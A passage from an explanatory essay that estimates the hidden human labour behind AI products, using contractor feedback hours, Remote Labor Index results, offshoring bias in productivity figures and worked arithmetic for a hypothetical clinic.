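| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

The formula probably understates the labour saved, since Claude surely helps with much of the work that people lead. But Anthropic may have used any saving to do more research, in which case its staff work as many hours as before and achieve more. That would reduce the labour per unit of output without reducing the number of people.

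Both percentages concern work inside the company, not contractors' time, which could be large. Constantin described 133 million conversations in which contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models over 11 months. At one minute each, they would have taken 2.2 million hours, the work of nearly 1,400 people full time. The one-minute figure is a guess, and contractors may have run several conversations at once, but even at 15 seconds each the work would have occupied about 340 people full time.

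### Whole projects without help

A test run independently of the seller can measure how often an AI system completes work without human help. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each project included a brief, the client's files and the work a paid professional had delivered. AI agents received the brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work as at least equal to the professional's.

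In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six of 240). Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a baseline rather than an estimate of what they can do at the end of 2026.

The index's success rate for unaided work sets a demanding standard and, like any such rate, does not convert directly into labour saved. An agent that produces nine tenths of a good building plan fails the test, although an architect who finished the plan might save days. When an agent succeeds, the client still has to check the work.

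The professionals took an average of about 29 hours per project. If a client tried an agent on every project and hired a person whenever it failed, a 2.5% success rate would save an average of about 43 minutes per project. A client who needed longer than that to check the agent's work would lose time. At a 50% success rate, the client could spend more than 14 hours checking each project before losing time. The median project took only about 11.5 hours, so these limits would shrink by more than half if the agents succeeded mainly on typical or short projects.

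### When the work moves abroad

Companies and governments also judge automation by productivity, or output per hour worked. Productivity can rise when a company buys the same human work from a cheaper country, and a reader who knows the company has just adopted AI will naturally credit the software.

In a hypothetical example, an American company uses software to transcribe a million medical recordings a year and charges $10 for each. Its staff work 50,000 hours a year, and it pays an American contractor $30 an hour for another 100,000 hours of correcting transcripts. It then moves the corrections to a contractor in the Philippines who charges $6 an hour, without changing the software.

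| | American contractor | Philippine contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Bill for correction | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| Value added (revenue minus the bill) | $7 million | $9.4 million |
| Value added per hour of the company's own staff | $140 | $188 |
| Human hours per recording, everyone included | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

Productivity seems to have risen by 34%, but each recording takes as much human time as before. Statisticians try to remove such effects by adjusting for prices. The adjustment fails here because statisticians usually follow each supplier's price over time, and neither contractor has changed its price. The price index therefore misses the saving from switching contractors, and the smaller bill looks as if the company had bought 80% less correction.

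Houseman, Kurz and colleagues (2011) named this problem in *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing*. They estimated that between 1997 and 2007 it inflated annual growth in manufacturing's real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and annual growth in multifactor productivity (output relative to labour, capital and purchased inputs combined) by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Houseman and colleagues studied factories that bought parts and materials from abroad, not AI. Extending their argument to annotation or remote order taking is an inference from how price indexes work, and the sources on AI labour used so far do not measure the bias. The SEC's findings on Presto show that agents in the Philippines and India did work that restaurant staff used to do, but include no prices from which to calculate the bias.

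The effect of AI labour on a whole economy is probably small. If American companies bought $10 billion of foreign data work a year that would have cost $50 billion at home, the $40 billion difference would be a little over 0.1% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. It would also raise the level of output once, without raising its growth every year. For a single company that relies on foreign reviewers, the distortion can be as large as in the example, so it matters most to anyone who treats one firm's productivity as evidence of what its AI can do.

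### The case that the labour is small

An engineer could fairly object that "automatic" does not mean "needs nobody". People call lifts, washing machines and telephone exchanges automatic because they replaced lift attendants, laundry workers and switchboard operators, even though they all need technicians. By that standard, a robotaxi can be automatic and still have remote assistants and cleaners. In Kaplan and colleagues' model, which includes those workers, robotaxis still involve fewer frontline jobs than conventional taxis.

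Training labour per request can also become negligible when enough people use a system. Mercor appears to have paid contractors $409 million in the first half of 2026, which would buy at most about 20 million hours at $20 an hour. If all of those hours went into one model that answered 500 million requests a day for a year, they would come to 0.4 seconds per request.

The same arithmetic applies to Just Walk Out at a small scale. A thousand people working full time for a year supply about 1.8 million hours. Amazon stated in April 2024 that it had sold over 18 million items in Just Walk Out shops. One such year of work spread over those items comes to about six minutes per item, far more than a cashier needs. Amazon disputes the head count, and those people also did other things, so six minutes is at best a rough upper estimate for that year. At a billion items, the same labour would come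 to about six seconds each. The labour an AI product uses per item can therefore fall from very high to low as sales grow, without any change in the software.

These arguments are correct about work that does not grow with use. In the clinic's formula that work is the upkeep, S, which approaches zero per call as the number of calls rises. But the work of helping with failed calls and checking bookings grows with the number of calls. However large the clinic becomes, its labour cannot fall below 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.15 minutes per call unless the software or the checking changes. That is 28% less than the receptionists' three minutes, so the saving is real but most of the work remains.

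Better software reduces the minimum human labour required, though not always in proportion to the fall in failures. The failures that remain are often the hard ones, as Bainbridge's argument about automation suggests. If the share of calls completed without human help rose from 90% to 99%, but each remaining failure took 40 minutes instead of eight, failures would fall by nine tenths while the time spent on them would only halve, from 0.8 minutes per call to 0.4. Checking time may fall further if experience shows that people can safely check a sample of the results. Software can also do some of the checking.

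An operator who believes that its labour is small and shrinking could settle the matter with fairly little data. Total hours consist of a fixed part and a part that grows with use, so two totals at different volumes are enough to separate them. The clinic needs 51.8 hours for 1,000 calls and 374.3 hours for 10,000:

- Hours that grow with use: (374.3 − 51.8) ÷ 9,000 = 0.0358 hours, or 2.15 minutes per call.
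- Fixed hours: 51.8 − (1,000 × 0.0358) = 16 a day.

An outsider could do this calculation without seeing the clinic's software or its unaided rate, and the clinic would reveal few secrets by publishing the totals. It works only if the software and the rules for checking stay the same between the two dates. With a third or fourth total, a reader could also see whether the part that grows with use was falling as the software improved.

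The totals would have to cover everyone in the wide account and list each country's hours separately, so that moving work abroad does not look like a reduction in labour. The operator would also have to publish the share of errors that reached users, because it can cut labour by letting more mistakes through. If hours per unit fell over several years while that share stayed level, the operator's claims of automation would be right. If only the operator's own hours fell, the work would have moved to people outside the company.
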